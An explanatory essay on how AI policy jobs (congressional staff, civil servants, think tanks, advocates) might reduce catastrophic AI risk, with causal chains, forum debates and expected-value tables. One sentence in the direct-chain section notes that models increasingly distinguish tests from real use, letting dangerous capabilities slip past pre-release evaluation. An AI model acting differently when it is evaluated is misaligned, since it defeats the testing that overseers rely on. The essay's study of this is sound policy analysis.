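# Theory of Impact for Careers in AI Policy: Assessing Direct and Indirect Effects

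## What AI policy jobs are and how they could reduce catastrophic risk

People who work in AI policy help decide how governments fund, use and regulate artificial intelligence. They include congressional aides, civil servants, political appointees, state officials, think-tank researchers and lobbyists. Some took the job because they believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that good policy would make one less likely. Anyone who takes a job for that reason needs a theory of impact, which is an explicit account of the steps by which work changes an outcome, in this case the risk of an AI catastrophe.

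Most writing about AI policy careers concerns the United States. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the federal government is likely to be the world's most consequential regulator of AI because it has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain.

### The risks and the policy levers

*California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Many people in the field use the term for much larger harms, up to humanity losing control over its own future.

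Three dangers come up repeatedly: misuse, loss of control and conflict. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for example to develop a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Conflict is the danger that rivalry between states over AI could end in war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes a slower version, in which a military or corporate race rushes people into handing decisions to AI systems.

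A policy lever is something a government can do about one of these dangers. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* pairs example levers with dangers. To counter misuse, governments could adopt liability rules, which make a company pay when its system causes serious harm, and insurance schemes that reward safeguards. To reduce the risk of conflict, they could make international agreements on safety standards and tie access to the most advanced chips to good safety and security practices. To guard against an AI takeover, they could require safety tests before a powerful system goes into use and fund research into making systems secure and auditable. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already administers export controls, which restrict the chips that American firms may sell abroad. The pairings are loose, since a testing rule could catch a model that helps a terrorist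 as well as one that evades its operators.

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. California's statute mainly requires disclosure, rather than the compulsory testing that people outside the field tend to imagine. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, and tell state agencies about critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

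### The jobs and a newcomer's day

Each of the 535 members of Congress has a separate office, staffed by aides who work only for that member and are known as personal staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) is a good guide to their work because it analyzes 1,377 job advertisements that members placed over about a decade. Staff assistants, the most junior aides, answer the telephone, greet visitors and arrange Capitol tours. Legislative correspondents, who are usually early in their careers, research and draft replies to constituents' letters and keep the mail system running. Little of this work involves AI unless constituents write in about it.

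Legislative assistants are the most junior staff who routinely draft bills and amendments. They also write memos, floor statements and talking points, and meet advocacy groups. The advertised jobs cover one to nine issues, so an assistant may have to divide the week between AI, farming and veterans' health. A legislative director runs the legislative team (12 to 18 people in the Senate advertisements) and oversees the advice on how to vote. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and manages strategy, personnel and budget. Titles are only a rough guide to what someone does. The Congressional Research Service found that the duties attached to a title vary between offices, as do the titles given to much the same job.

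Committee staff work for a committee and usually specialise in its subjects. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* lists a junior committee aide's duties as doing background research, drafting oversight letters, and preparing witness lists and briefing papers for hearings. A professional staff member, one or two levels higher, plans those hearings, drafts bills, and deals with agencies and interest groups. The staff director manages the committee's legislative work and negotiates with the other party's staff. Policy aides answer either to the chair, who comes from the majority party, or to the ranking member, who leads the minority. Committees decide whether a bill advances, which is why, according to 80,000 Hours, their staff often have more direct influence over policy than personal staff do.

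The executive branch has about three million people. The great majority of agency staff are career civil servants, who carry out policy and stay when the presidency changes hands. The White House chooses roughly 4,000 political appointees, who set direction and usually leave when the administration changes. A junior civil servant might help measure what new models can do at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or work on chip controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The openings for influence at that level are modest and procedural, such as commenting on a draft report or joining an internal working group. Newcomers rarely start in the White House, where most staff arrive with years of experience from elsewhere.

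State legislatures do similar work with fewer staff, often in only a few months of the year. Technical expertise is scarcer there, so one aide who understands AI can have more influence. The work can also be very rushed. When SB 53 came before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the committee set out the bill's definitions and opponents in its analysis, and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had been in print only since late the previous week.

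Think tanks and advocacy groups mostly have no legal powers, so they try to influence the people who do. A junior researcher mainly reads and writes. TechCongress (2025), which places technologists in Congress, published a newcomer's account of work consisting of reports, hearings and academic studies, with panel discussions on Capitol Hill in between. Advocacy staff spend more of their time meeting policymakers or persuading constituents to phone their senators. Results are sporadic in both kinds of work. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, as saying that most think tanks would fail most of the time if they were judged on getting policy implemented.

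A policy fellowship is a funded placement, usually of one or two years, in a legislative office, agency or think tank, and it is a way into the jobs above. For example, TechCongress (2026) tells applicants that they will choose a member of Congress or committee with its help, report to a senior aide such as a legislative director, and do work similar to that of other staff.

### Direct, indirect and counterfactual effects

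A direct, or first-order, effect is a change that the job's own outputs bring about, such as a clause in a bill, a hearing or a rule. An indirect effect comes later or through other people. For example, an aide might rise to a more powerful post, introduce two people who go on to write a law, or win respect for an idea that no politician would have supported before.

Indirect effects, also called "second-order effects", include both effects that come later and effects that work through other people. A promotion five years from now is a later effect, but it works through the same person. If a Senate aide copies a think-tank memo into an amendment next week, the memo's writer affects policy through someone else, with hardly any delay. An argument for one kind of effect doesn't support the other, and the evidence for them also differs. A career record can show whether the promotion came, but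 influence on a colleague may leave no trace outside drafts, emails and memories.

Either kind of effect has to be measured against a baseline. The counterfactual effect of a job is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person hired had not done the work. Replaceability is the extent to which the next candidate would have done the same work. If an aide wrote a good clause but the runner-up for the job would have written the same one, hiring the aide made no difference to the clause.

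Someone in a competitive job can still make a difference, even if another candidate would have taken it. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons: the employer might have found nobody else at that salary, the top candidate may be considerably better than the next, and the runner-up is now free to do something useful elsewhere. Values matter as well as ability. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* covers charity staff and civil servants on uncontroversial work, where the next-best candidate probably wants the same things. It explicitly excludes party politics, where that candidate may not. An aide who worries about AI catastrophe is probably closer to the party politics case, because in most congressional offices the runner-up would have been competent but would have spent the time on another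 issue. A fellowship that selects from people who all worry about AI is closer to the charity case.

Career capital is the skills, knowledge, credentials and contacts that make later work more effective (80,000 Hours' *Career capital* also counts money). A policy window is a short period in which governments can act on an issue they could not act on before. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three separate streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in the problem stream people come to see a situation as something for government to fix, in the policy stream experts develop and compare solutions, and the politics stream consists of elections and the rest of the political environment. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. For example,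 Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*.

### A direct chain, link by link

Suppose a junior legislative assistant drafts a clause requiring developers of the most capable AI models to test, before release, whether each model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Six things must then go right, in sequence, for the clause to reduce the risk.

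1. The aide gets the clause written. Mail and eight other subjects may eat the week, a superior may strike the clause out, or the aide may get the technical wording wrong and require a test of the wrong thing.
2. The member introduces it. Most members care first about re-election and may see no votes in it. Some bills are also just for show, and nobody intends to push them.
3. Congress passes it and the president signs. Stand-alone bills rarely get through, so the clause will probably have to ride on a bill that must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Every committee and leadership office along the way can dilute it, delay it or drop it.
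4. An agency implements it. Somebody has to decide which models count, which tests are good enough and what follows from a bad result. That takes money and specialists, and the White House may have other priorities for the agency by then. 80,000 Hours considers implementation a bigger bottleneck, often, than a shortage of good ideas.
5. The company changes its practice. It may do the minimum, or it may have been running such tests already. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. For a company like that the clause turns a habit into a duty, which is worth having if the habit would otherwise have lapsed, but it adds no new test.
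6. Risk falls. This link gets the least attention and may be the shakiest. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict risk in the real world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could slip through, and a clean result would then reassure people wrongly. The clause does nothing, either, about developers beyond the reach of American law.

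The chances multiply along the chain. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the previous one has held, which is very optimistic for the third, the whole chain holds about one time in four. That can still be a good bet when the harm in question is enormous. But a clause the aide helped write is evidence about the first link only, and the question of what would have happened without the aide arises again at every later link. Another office may have had a similar clause ready. If the clause does work, the committee aide who kept it in the bill and the civil servant who made it enforceable were as necessary as the person who first wrote it.

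### An indirect chain

Now take a legislative correspondent who answers letters all day and drafts nothing about AI. The case for that job runs through a later one:

first job → career capital → senior post → open policy window → a different decision → implementation → changed company practice → lower risk

Contacts and seniority reduce risk only if they eventually lead to a decision. The last three links are then the same as for the junior aide's clause: the decision's effect depends on how an agency implements it, how a company responds, and what testing can detect.

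The earlier steps can also fail. The correspondent may learn how bills move and win the trust of useful people, then burn out and leave, since long hours, low job security and high turnover are normal in this work. The senior post may cover an unrelated area, such as transport. Congressional jobs are nearly always partisan, so the correspondent may reach the right committee while the other party runs it. Years of fitting in may also have weakened the concern about AI that motivated the plan. Even if a chance to influence policy does come, the next candidate for the senior post might have made the same decision.

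Influential policy roles also take time to reach. The Senate Employment Office suggests up to two or so years of experience for a correspondent, at least three to five for someone with a full policy portfolio, and eight to ten for someone running a committee's staff. Strong performers can move faster, and 80,000 Hours thinks someone can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. How much this matters depends on timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will be powerful enough that the decisive policy choices must be made. If those choices come within three to five years, a correspondent who starts today could plausibly be drafting clauses by then, but would be very unlikely to be running a committee's staff.

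## What people in AI policy say their work is for

The two chains above are reconstructions, but people in the field have also described how they expect their work to help, in career guides, forum threads, interviews and a few surveys. Most of them discuss what organisations, or the field as a whole, should do. Hardly any of these accounts come from aides or civil servants explaining their own jobs, so it is much harder to find out what a legislative assistant thinks their work is for than what a think tank does.

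### Four theories

One theory, which the legislative correspondent's chain also follows, is to gain position and trust now and use them later. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to get into the field, build relationships and learn how policy works, and then "cash out that career capital" by moving into a more targeted job. The same guide tells readers to work backwards from the issues that matter most, choosing among inputs to AI such as chips and talent, applications such as cyber operations, and levers such as testing or export controls. This gives them a reason to prefer one office to another. Without it, they have only a plan to become influential, and may not find out for years whether it was a good one.

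Researchers more often describe their work as producing knowledge that later decision makers can use. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out this theory in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) and called it the asset-decision model. Nobody can yet say exactly which decisions about advanced AI will matter most, or who will make them, but researchers can build assets that would help whoever does. The assets Dafoe lists include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

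Dafoe distinguishes two views of where the value of research comes from. On the product model, it comes from answering a well-defined question. On the field-building model, most of it comes from the people who do the research. Working on today's problems trains experts and makes them known, so that somebody competent is available when an unforeseen question comes up. A paper on facial recognition that no official ever reads has failed on the product model, but it may have succeeded on the field-building model, provided its author goes on to advise a minister about something more important. This makes the field-building model hard to refute. It is also close to the position theory, with expertise in place of rank.

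Others want to talk to officials now about the danger and what to do about it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes four levels a policymaker can reach. The first is learning that serious people think there is a big problem, the second is being convinced of it, the third is actively pushing for safety, and the top level is doing so even at the risk of some political harm. The essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Congress is further along than most places. Forty current members, about 7 per cent of Congress, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), and the essay counts roughly three at the top level.

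People who hold this theory expect a single meeting to do little, so they go back repeatedly and try to get independent people to make the same case. The essay's best example is Samuel Buteau, who worked alone on the Canadian Parliament for the campaign group ControlAI. Buteau formed a cross-party group of MPs who publicly signed a statement about superintelligence, and according to the essay, this effort set off a series of parliamentary hearings.

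The remaining theory is to build pressure from outside, so that doing nothing becomes politically risky. Its model is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to make one demand until governments had to discuss it. So far, AI barely appears in polls that ask people which issues matter most to them, although concern is rising among people asked about AI directly. The CeSIA essay cites a 2025 report by the research group Seismic as suggesting that the public may come to worry about catastrophe through concerns they already have, such as jobs or mental health. If that is right, an organiser working on AI and employment could help reduce the risk of catastrophe without mentioning it at first.

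People can hold several of these theories at once, but one person can't always act on them all in the same job. An aide who tells every visitor that AI may kill everyone loses trust that, under the position theory, they should preserve. The essay's author favours plain speaking but concedes that international institutions invite CeSIA to discussions partly because it looks like a serious organisation, and that pure advocacy groups can only get so far with those institutions. The proposed answer is for some people to work inside institutions while others speak out from outside, which may work for the field but doesn't help an individual choose between the two roles.

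The essay also estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and favors parity or even three advocates for every researcher. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that failed to secure funding, had made many of the same points in a series of posts in 2025. The argument is that good measures already exist but nobody enforces them. For example, governments have known for years that companies selling synthetic DNA could screen their orders for dangerous sequences, but the American government still doesn't require it. Companies under competitive pressure won't adopt such measures by themselves, so what's missing is political will. Some people have tried to estimate how much more of it would be worth.

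The DNA example shows that one known measure has stalled, but not that more advocates would change that. A ratio of 3.6 researchers to each advocate isn't wrong in itself, since one advocate may need several researchers' work to have anything worth saying. The policy writer Dean Ball thinks that acting early would lock in a bad approach, administered by a government he regards as incompetent and self-serving. The essay's author replies that the disagreement depends on how likely catastrophe is, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, waiting is worse than a flawed law. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has warned that raising awareness backfires when advocates have nothing concrete to ask for, because alarmed people then race to build AI and found new AI companies. The author partly accepts this, but says the field now has clear requests to make. The author also runs an organisation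 that does the kind of work the essay calls for, and discloses this in the essay.

### What organisations and funders have written down

Researchers in the field have developed terms for connecting their work to its purpose. Michael Aird, who then co-led AI governance work at the research group Rethink Priorities, discussed "theories of victory" and "intermediate goals" on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, 2023). A theory of victory is an account of how the world gets existential risk from AI under control. An intermediate goal is a more specific change that would help, such as better monitoring of large computing clusters or more government spending on security features in AI chips. Aird had helped run a survey that asked experts about such goals. The survey can show which goals specialists favour, but it doesn't explain how a particular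 task, such as an aide answering constituents' letters, helps achieve them.

Aird also said his team was starting to collect concrete policy ideas that the US government might carry out in the next five to ten years. He found it strange that nobody had done this already, and thought the reason was that the field was so small. So in mid-2023, a newcomer who wanted to know what to ask for once they had influence had no single list to look at.

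For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about theories of change between March 2023 and February 2024, on behalf of the research organisation FAR AI. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. He also asked which activity would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. Respondents talked most about technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation, and building up the basic science of AI. Governance research was among the activities they were most excited about. A recurring answer to his question about the field's mistakes was that it had historically ignored policy as a possible route to safety.

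These answers come from people who think about strategy for a living. McLean chose them for their seniority, their variety of backgrounds and opinions, and because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and many of those he quotes are technical researchers. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential group in the field, was available. A handful of respondents objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact. They may be right about the circles McLean sampled but wrong about junior staff in Congress, who weren't in his sample.

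By February 2026, policy ranked higher. The CeSIA essay reproduces a survey of AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, in which respondents named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The two groups surveyed differ too much to measure a change, but the later results don't suggest that policy is a neglected route. As in the earlier survey, the respondents were leaders giving their views on where effort should go.

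It is harder to find out how organisations check whether the people they steer into policy have done any good. Some of the evidence is in *Nathan Young's Quick takes* (2019), a long-running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who fund or do this work talk to each other. In August 2026 Young complained that he couldn't tell what the Centre for Effective Altruism's vision was, beyond perhaps "Do AI safety/policy work". The Centre runs conferences and groups that lead some people into AI careers. James Herbert, another contributor, replied that it tracks career changes. Young said this seemed weak, because it counted careers without distinguishing between them and made no attempt at attribution. Herbert recalled that 80,000 Hours had dropped an older impact measure some years earlier and now mostly reports engagement with its services, with an occasional survey. He also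 understood that Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, likes grantees to send individual case histories, which somebody then codes.

Herbert was working partly from memory, so the details may be wrong. But if his description is roughly right, these organisations record whether a person entered a relevant career, the first link in the indirect chain, much more systematically than what the person did next.

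Some of the missing reasoning may exist in private. In the same thread in December 2024, Peter Wildeford, who runs organisations in the field, wrote that outsiders can hardly evaluate AI organisations without a lot of private information, which had greatly changed his own view of which ones were good. He then recommended three policy groups that individual staff at Open Philanthropy had also recommended. A donor who trusts Wildeford can act on his recommendations, but donors and job applicants can't check the reasoning behind them.

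### The argument over who went to Washington

Three years earlier, Young's thread had led to a much harsher argument, this time about individuals. Richard Ngo had just given a talk at a conference in Berlin about errors in AI governance, including a lack of concrete policy suggestions. On 10 September 2023, Young noted that the journalist Matt Yglesias had said the same a year before, and asked why nobody had listened.

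Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered the same day. He thought that "very few people who went to DC" to work on AI policy had chosen careers well suited to proposing policies against existential risk from AI. In his view, they had mostly tried to help the government or to become influential in the parts of it close to AI. He thought almost nobody in Washington had the job of thinking about how AI policy relates to existential risk, and that people were there to gain influence so they could steer the conversation later. Habryka found this very sad and counted it among the community's worst mistakes. He wasn't confident in this picture, though, and asked whether other people had a different one.

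Habryka credits these people with a theory of impact, the position theory, but thinks that far too many people were relying on it at once. He doesn't say how many people he had in mind, how he knew what their jobs involved, or what share of them would have been enough.

Lukas Gloor replied the next day. He agreed that the jobs Habryka wanted hardly existed, and said this was the explanation. Government doesn't advertise for people to think about AI and extinction, and people who aren't already near the top can rarely write their own job description, especially one so unusual. He also thought the strategy could work. AI risk had gone mainstream, and some groups in government were starting to work on it directly. Someone who already had a related job and plenty of contacts would be well placed to join or even lead such a group.

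Gloor conceded much of Habryka's point by adding a condition. He said the strategy works only if people make career decisions on their own initiative, understand AI risk in enough detail to find useful work when the chance comes, and avoid the complacency in which "down the line never comes until it's too late". He could imagine that many people had taken policy jobs in Washington or London intending to help with AI later, and would probably achieve little because they weren't proactive enough or hadn't thought concretely about what would avert a catastrophe. Still, he believed he knew several exceptionally competent people in Washington who were about to do valuable things, though he said he wasn't particularly connected to that world.

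The two agree that few such jobs existed and that waiting is dangerous. They differ over how many of the people waiting would move when it mattered, and neither had data on that. Gloor's defence was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when a federal centre tests AI models and states are passing laws about them. Someone who took a general technology job in 2020 could fairly say there was no AI risk job to take, but someone who takes one in 2026 needs another reason for not working on AI risk directly, such as a lack of experience or a better chance of promotion.

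Other people in the thread disputed whether the field had lacked proposals. One pointed to a bill drafted by Thomas Larsen, which seemed concrete enough, and asked whether the objection was that the bill wasn't any good. Young said he was going by what Ngo had told the conference. Ollie Base, who posted Ngo's slide, thought that lots of people had been working on policy detail, or calling for it, and that this hadn't received enough attention. He found reasonable Ngo's explanation that people had expected AI to take off fast while politics carried on as usual, which would have given them little reason to spend 2021 drafting bills.

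The contributor weeatquince blamed the funders, saying that Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were so risk-averse that they would hardly pay anyone to meet policymakers unless they already knew the person extremely well. weeatquince added that the funders weren't policy people, knew little about countries other than the United States, and had too little time to fix either problem. Some people, by this account, had used the supposed lack of proposals as a reason to fund several more years of academic work first. weeatquince thought this was the wrong order, since the field already had more than enough suggestions to get started and would never design really good policies without dealing with policymakers.

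This is one frustrated contributor's view of the funders, though the CeSIA essay makes a similar complaint three years later, that funders treat a second group saying the same thing as redundant. The two sides in the disagreement over proposals are probably talking about different things. There were ideas and at least one draft bill, but there was no shared list, as Aird's remark confirms, and few of the ideas were in a form that a busy congressional office could use.

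### Fifty to seventy meetings with congressional staff

Akash Wasil had tested this a few months before the thread. He describes the experience in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between him, writing as Orpheus, and hath. In the spring of 2023 he was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on a response to a government consultation about AI accountability. He asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance what they knew about talking to Congress. The vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk. Most said that talking to Congress seemed important, neglected and confusing, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

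He went anyway, in May and June. He emailed technology policy staff and had about 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few with legislative directors. He wanted to raise awareness of the risks, find out how offices thought about them and what they wanted to do about AI, and get comments on his own ideas, which included a licensing regime for advanced AI.

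The staff were more receptive to the subject than Wasil had expected. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, and many badly wanted someone to explain AI to them. Most didn't intend to work on the problem themselves, but were glad that someone else was. About one in ten offices was considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Many people asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, which he didn't. He says that next time he would bring some, along with a one-page summary and business cards.

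That request for draft text is the best evidence on the dispute in Young's thread, because it comes from the people who would have used the proposals. An office that likes an idea wants a short text already written like a bill. A 20-page consultation response like the one Wasil's group produced doesn't meet that need, however concrete its recommendations are.

Wasil says a pleasant conversation proves little, because staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. He puts more weight on the minority of cases in which people kept sending him questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals with him. Two introduced him to members of Congress. Although the project began by putting the case directly to officials, he guesses that most of the trip's value came from finding allies. He counts about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation,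 which is 6 to 8 per cent of the people he met if every meeting was with a different person.

Through the meetings, Wasil also learned about other people who worked on AI policy because they feared catastrophe. He thought that roughly the top tenth of thinkers were talented and had reasonable theories of change, but that many others who said they were interested in AI policy lacked a basic understanding of how advanced AI might cause a disaster. His account is better evidence about individuals than most of what exists, because he had talked to some of them, but it is one visitor's impression, formed within months and influenced partly by people who had discouraged his project.

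Wasil said that Habryka's criticism resonated with him. He wanted people to be more explicit about what they believe, which policies they want, and which wins and losses they can point to. Otherwise, he feared, the field would give power and money to people who build up influence but never use it. He could see why track records are hard to judge. Some information is secret, and good relationships are useful but aren't results in themselves. Many plans are also unlikely to succeed. Someone may cultivate an official who has perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of ever becoming highly relevant to AI regulation, so even a good plan will usually show nothing. A record of losses is therefore as necessary as a record of wins, because without it nobody can tell an unlikely plan that failed from one that had no chance.

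Wasil's own account contains a counterexample. He helped draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and came to think this had been over a hundred times more impactful than many other things he did. At the time, it was one of about 20 projects on a list and had what he calls a "kind-of-fuzzy theory-of-change". McLean's sceptics could cite this example. But the statement took little of anyone's time, so acting on a fuzzy theory risked little. The risk is much greater for a job that takes five years to have an effect, since nobody can try 20 careers and keep the best.

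Reviewing the dialogue later, Wasil thought the useful message had changed within a couple of years. In his view, people in Washington now accepted that AI mattered for national security, so visitors no longer needed to spend their meetings making that case. He wanted them to explain particular dangers clearly, especially the danger of AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, and to bring concrete proposals, such as draft legislative language or a memo asking a named agency for a specific action.

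### What silence can show

None of this shows how many aides and civil servants have a worked-out theory of impact. Their silence is weak evidence that few do, because people in these jobs have strong reasons not to discuss one publicly. A congressional aide who published a plan to use the office to reduce extinction risk would be telling the member that the member's own priorities came second, and would give opponents grounds to attack. If the plan depended on trust, publishing it could make it fail. Press criticism of fellows whose placements were paid for by AI safety donors has made these risks clearer. Civil servants also have to look impartial to the next administration.

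An aide's silence is only weak evidence that they have no theory of impact. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that an aide does or doesn't have a clear theory, and that 90 per cent of aides with a theory would publish nothing about it, as would 98 per cent of those without one. On learning that the aide has published nothing, the observer should raise the probability that there is no theory from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. These figures are invented, but any plausible pair of rates for a serving aide gives much the same answer. Silence is stronger evidence when someone is free to speak. If only 40 per cent of advocates with a theory would publish nothing, and the other assumptions stay the same, the probability rises to about 71 per cent.

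However, even organisations that are free to speak often keep quiet. The head of CeSIA reports that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely about existential risk in private obscure the subject in public. CeSIA did the same when it removed the page about risks from its website, which its head now regrets. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own submission.

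Searching for exact words can also miss people who express an idea in other terms. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports such a search of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. Only one contained "takeover" and 15 contained "superintelligence", while 518 contained "cyber". A reader who looked for the idea rather than the word found that about 7 per cent raised loss-of-control concerns, although fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or anything comparable. Searching aides' public writing for "theory of impact" would make the same mistake on a smaller scale. An aide who has spent two years on export controls may have a precise idea of how they reduce the risk, but may have written about them only in terms of competition with China.

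The hidden think-tank views show that people privately believe in the danger, but not that they know how their jobs reduce it. Wasil met staffers who were worried about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it, and an aide who moved to Washington out of worry could be in the same position.

Private accounts of what people in AI policy hope to achieve would be far more informative than the absence of public ones. An aide can write down which decision they hope to influence, what they would ask for and by when, and show it to a trusted mentor or funder without publishing it. A researcher could collect such accounts in confidence from a whole cohort, including people who have since left policy, and compare them with what happened. The surveys of leaders and experts described here don't do this, so "very few" is still only Habryka's impression.

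## Estimating the value of a policy job by calculation

Expected value is the standard way to judge whether long shots like the ones Wasil described are worth trying. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of £100 has an expected value of £10, although the bet pays either £100 or nothing.

Policy work suits this kind of reasoning because its results are uneven. 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a guide to the British civil service, describes government decisions as negotiations between groups with power. An official's influence usually doesn't change the outcome, but occasionally it does. The guide compares this with voting, where one vote has a tiny chance of changing the result and a large effect if it does.

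### The two terms

The direct value of a policy job is a product of three numbers:

chance that decision makers adopt an output × chance that they would not have adopted it anyway × its effect on risk

The indirect value has more steps:

chance of staying in policy × chance of reaching a post with authority × chance that a major decision falls due there × chance of using the post for the original purpose × chance of acting differently from a replacement × effect of the decision on risk

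Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that someone uses a senior post for the original purpose should therefore be estimated for people who stayed and won promotion, and it may be lower for them than for newcomers. 80,000 Hours' *Party politics* notes a widespread belief that seeking power corrupts people, and warns that pressure to follow the party line makes it hard to stick to one's values. If offices promote the aides who fit in best, a newcomer's sincerity is a poor guide to this probability.

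It is hard to state an effect on catastrophic risk as a percentage, so a cruder unit helps: the reduction in risk from getting one major decision right, such as whether the United States makes testing compulsory for the most capable models. This unit is enough to compare a job's direct and indirect value, but comparing the job with technical research requires an estimate of how large the reduction is. If getting one major decision right cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, a job worth 0.005 major decisions cuts it by one chance in 20,000.

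### A worked example

This table estimates the value of the work of a legislative assistant who spends part of their time on AI and hopes to advance. All the figures are guesses, including those in the cautious and hopeful columns.

| Factor | Middle | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** decision makers adopt the clause | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| They would not have adopted it anyway | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
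| Effect, in major decisions | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **Direct value** | **0.002** | **0.00025** | **0.016** |
| **Indirect:** the aide stays in policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Reaches a post with authority | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A major decision falls due there | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Uses the post for the original purpose | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Acts differently from a replacement | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Effect, in major decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
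| **Indirect value** | **0.0054** | **0.00027** | **0.06** |

With the middle figures, the direct value is 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 major decisions, and the indirect value is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0054. The indirect value is 2.7 times as large, even though the aide has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever being in the right post at the right time with the original purpose intact. It is larger because the later decision counts as a whole major decision, while the clause counts as a tenth of one.

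Now suppose that AI develops quickly, and that three-quarters of the decisions the aide might have influenced are made too early for the aide to affect them. The indirect value falls to a quarter of its original size, or 0.00135. The direct value is then about one and a half times as large, which reverses the ranking. The two are equal when 37 per cent of the indirect value remains. Even an aide who was sure of every other number would need a view on AI timelines before choosing between a job drafting AI clauses now and one with better prospects of promotion.

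Leaving the direct value unchanged slightly overstates it, because a clause that passes next year but needs three years of rule-making can also come too late. But the indirect route usually takes longer, and in some institutions much longer. In the British civil service, 80,000 Hours estimates that it takes about four years to get from a graduate scheme to grade 7, a middle-management grade, and about 15 to reach the lowest grade of the senior civil service. If the decisive choices come within five years, someone starting on a graduate scheme now has almost no chance of reaching a senior post there in time. For the United States, 80,000 Hours advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to consider faster routes, such as a short master's degree instead of a law degree or doctorate.

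The outer columns show that the comparison is weak even before considering timelines. The direct value ranges over a factor of 64 and the indirect value over a factor of more than 200, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. The indirect range is wider mainly because it multiplies more guesses together. The errors in those guesses are probably correlated, since someone who is optimistic about their own promotion is likely to be optimistic about their own integrity too. This makes it more likely that every guess is wrong in the same direction than if the errors were independent.

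### Who else would have done it

Both terms include a discount for what would have happened anyway. The 0.2 in the direct term means that in four out of five cases where the clause passes, an equivalent clause would have passed without this aide. The 0.3 in the indirect term accounts for what someone else would have done in the senior post.

The runner-up for the job would usually have achieved some, but not all, of what the aide achieved. If the runner-up would have got the same clause through a year later, the aide's contribution is one year of the protection the clause gives. If the runner-up would have settled for a weaker version, the contribution is the difference between the two versions. An analyst can allow for this by reducing either the probability or the effect, but reducing both for the same reason would double-count it.

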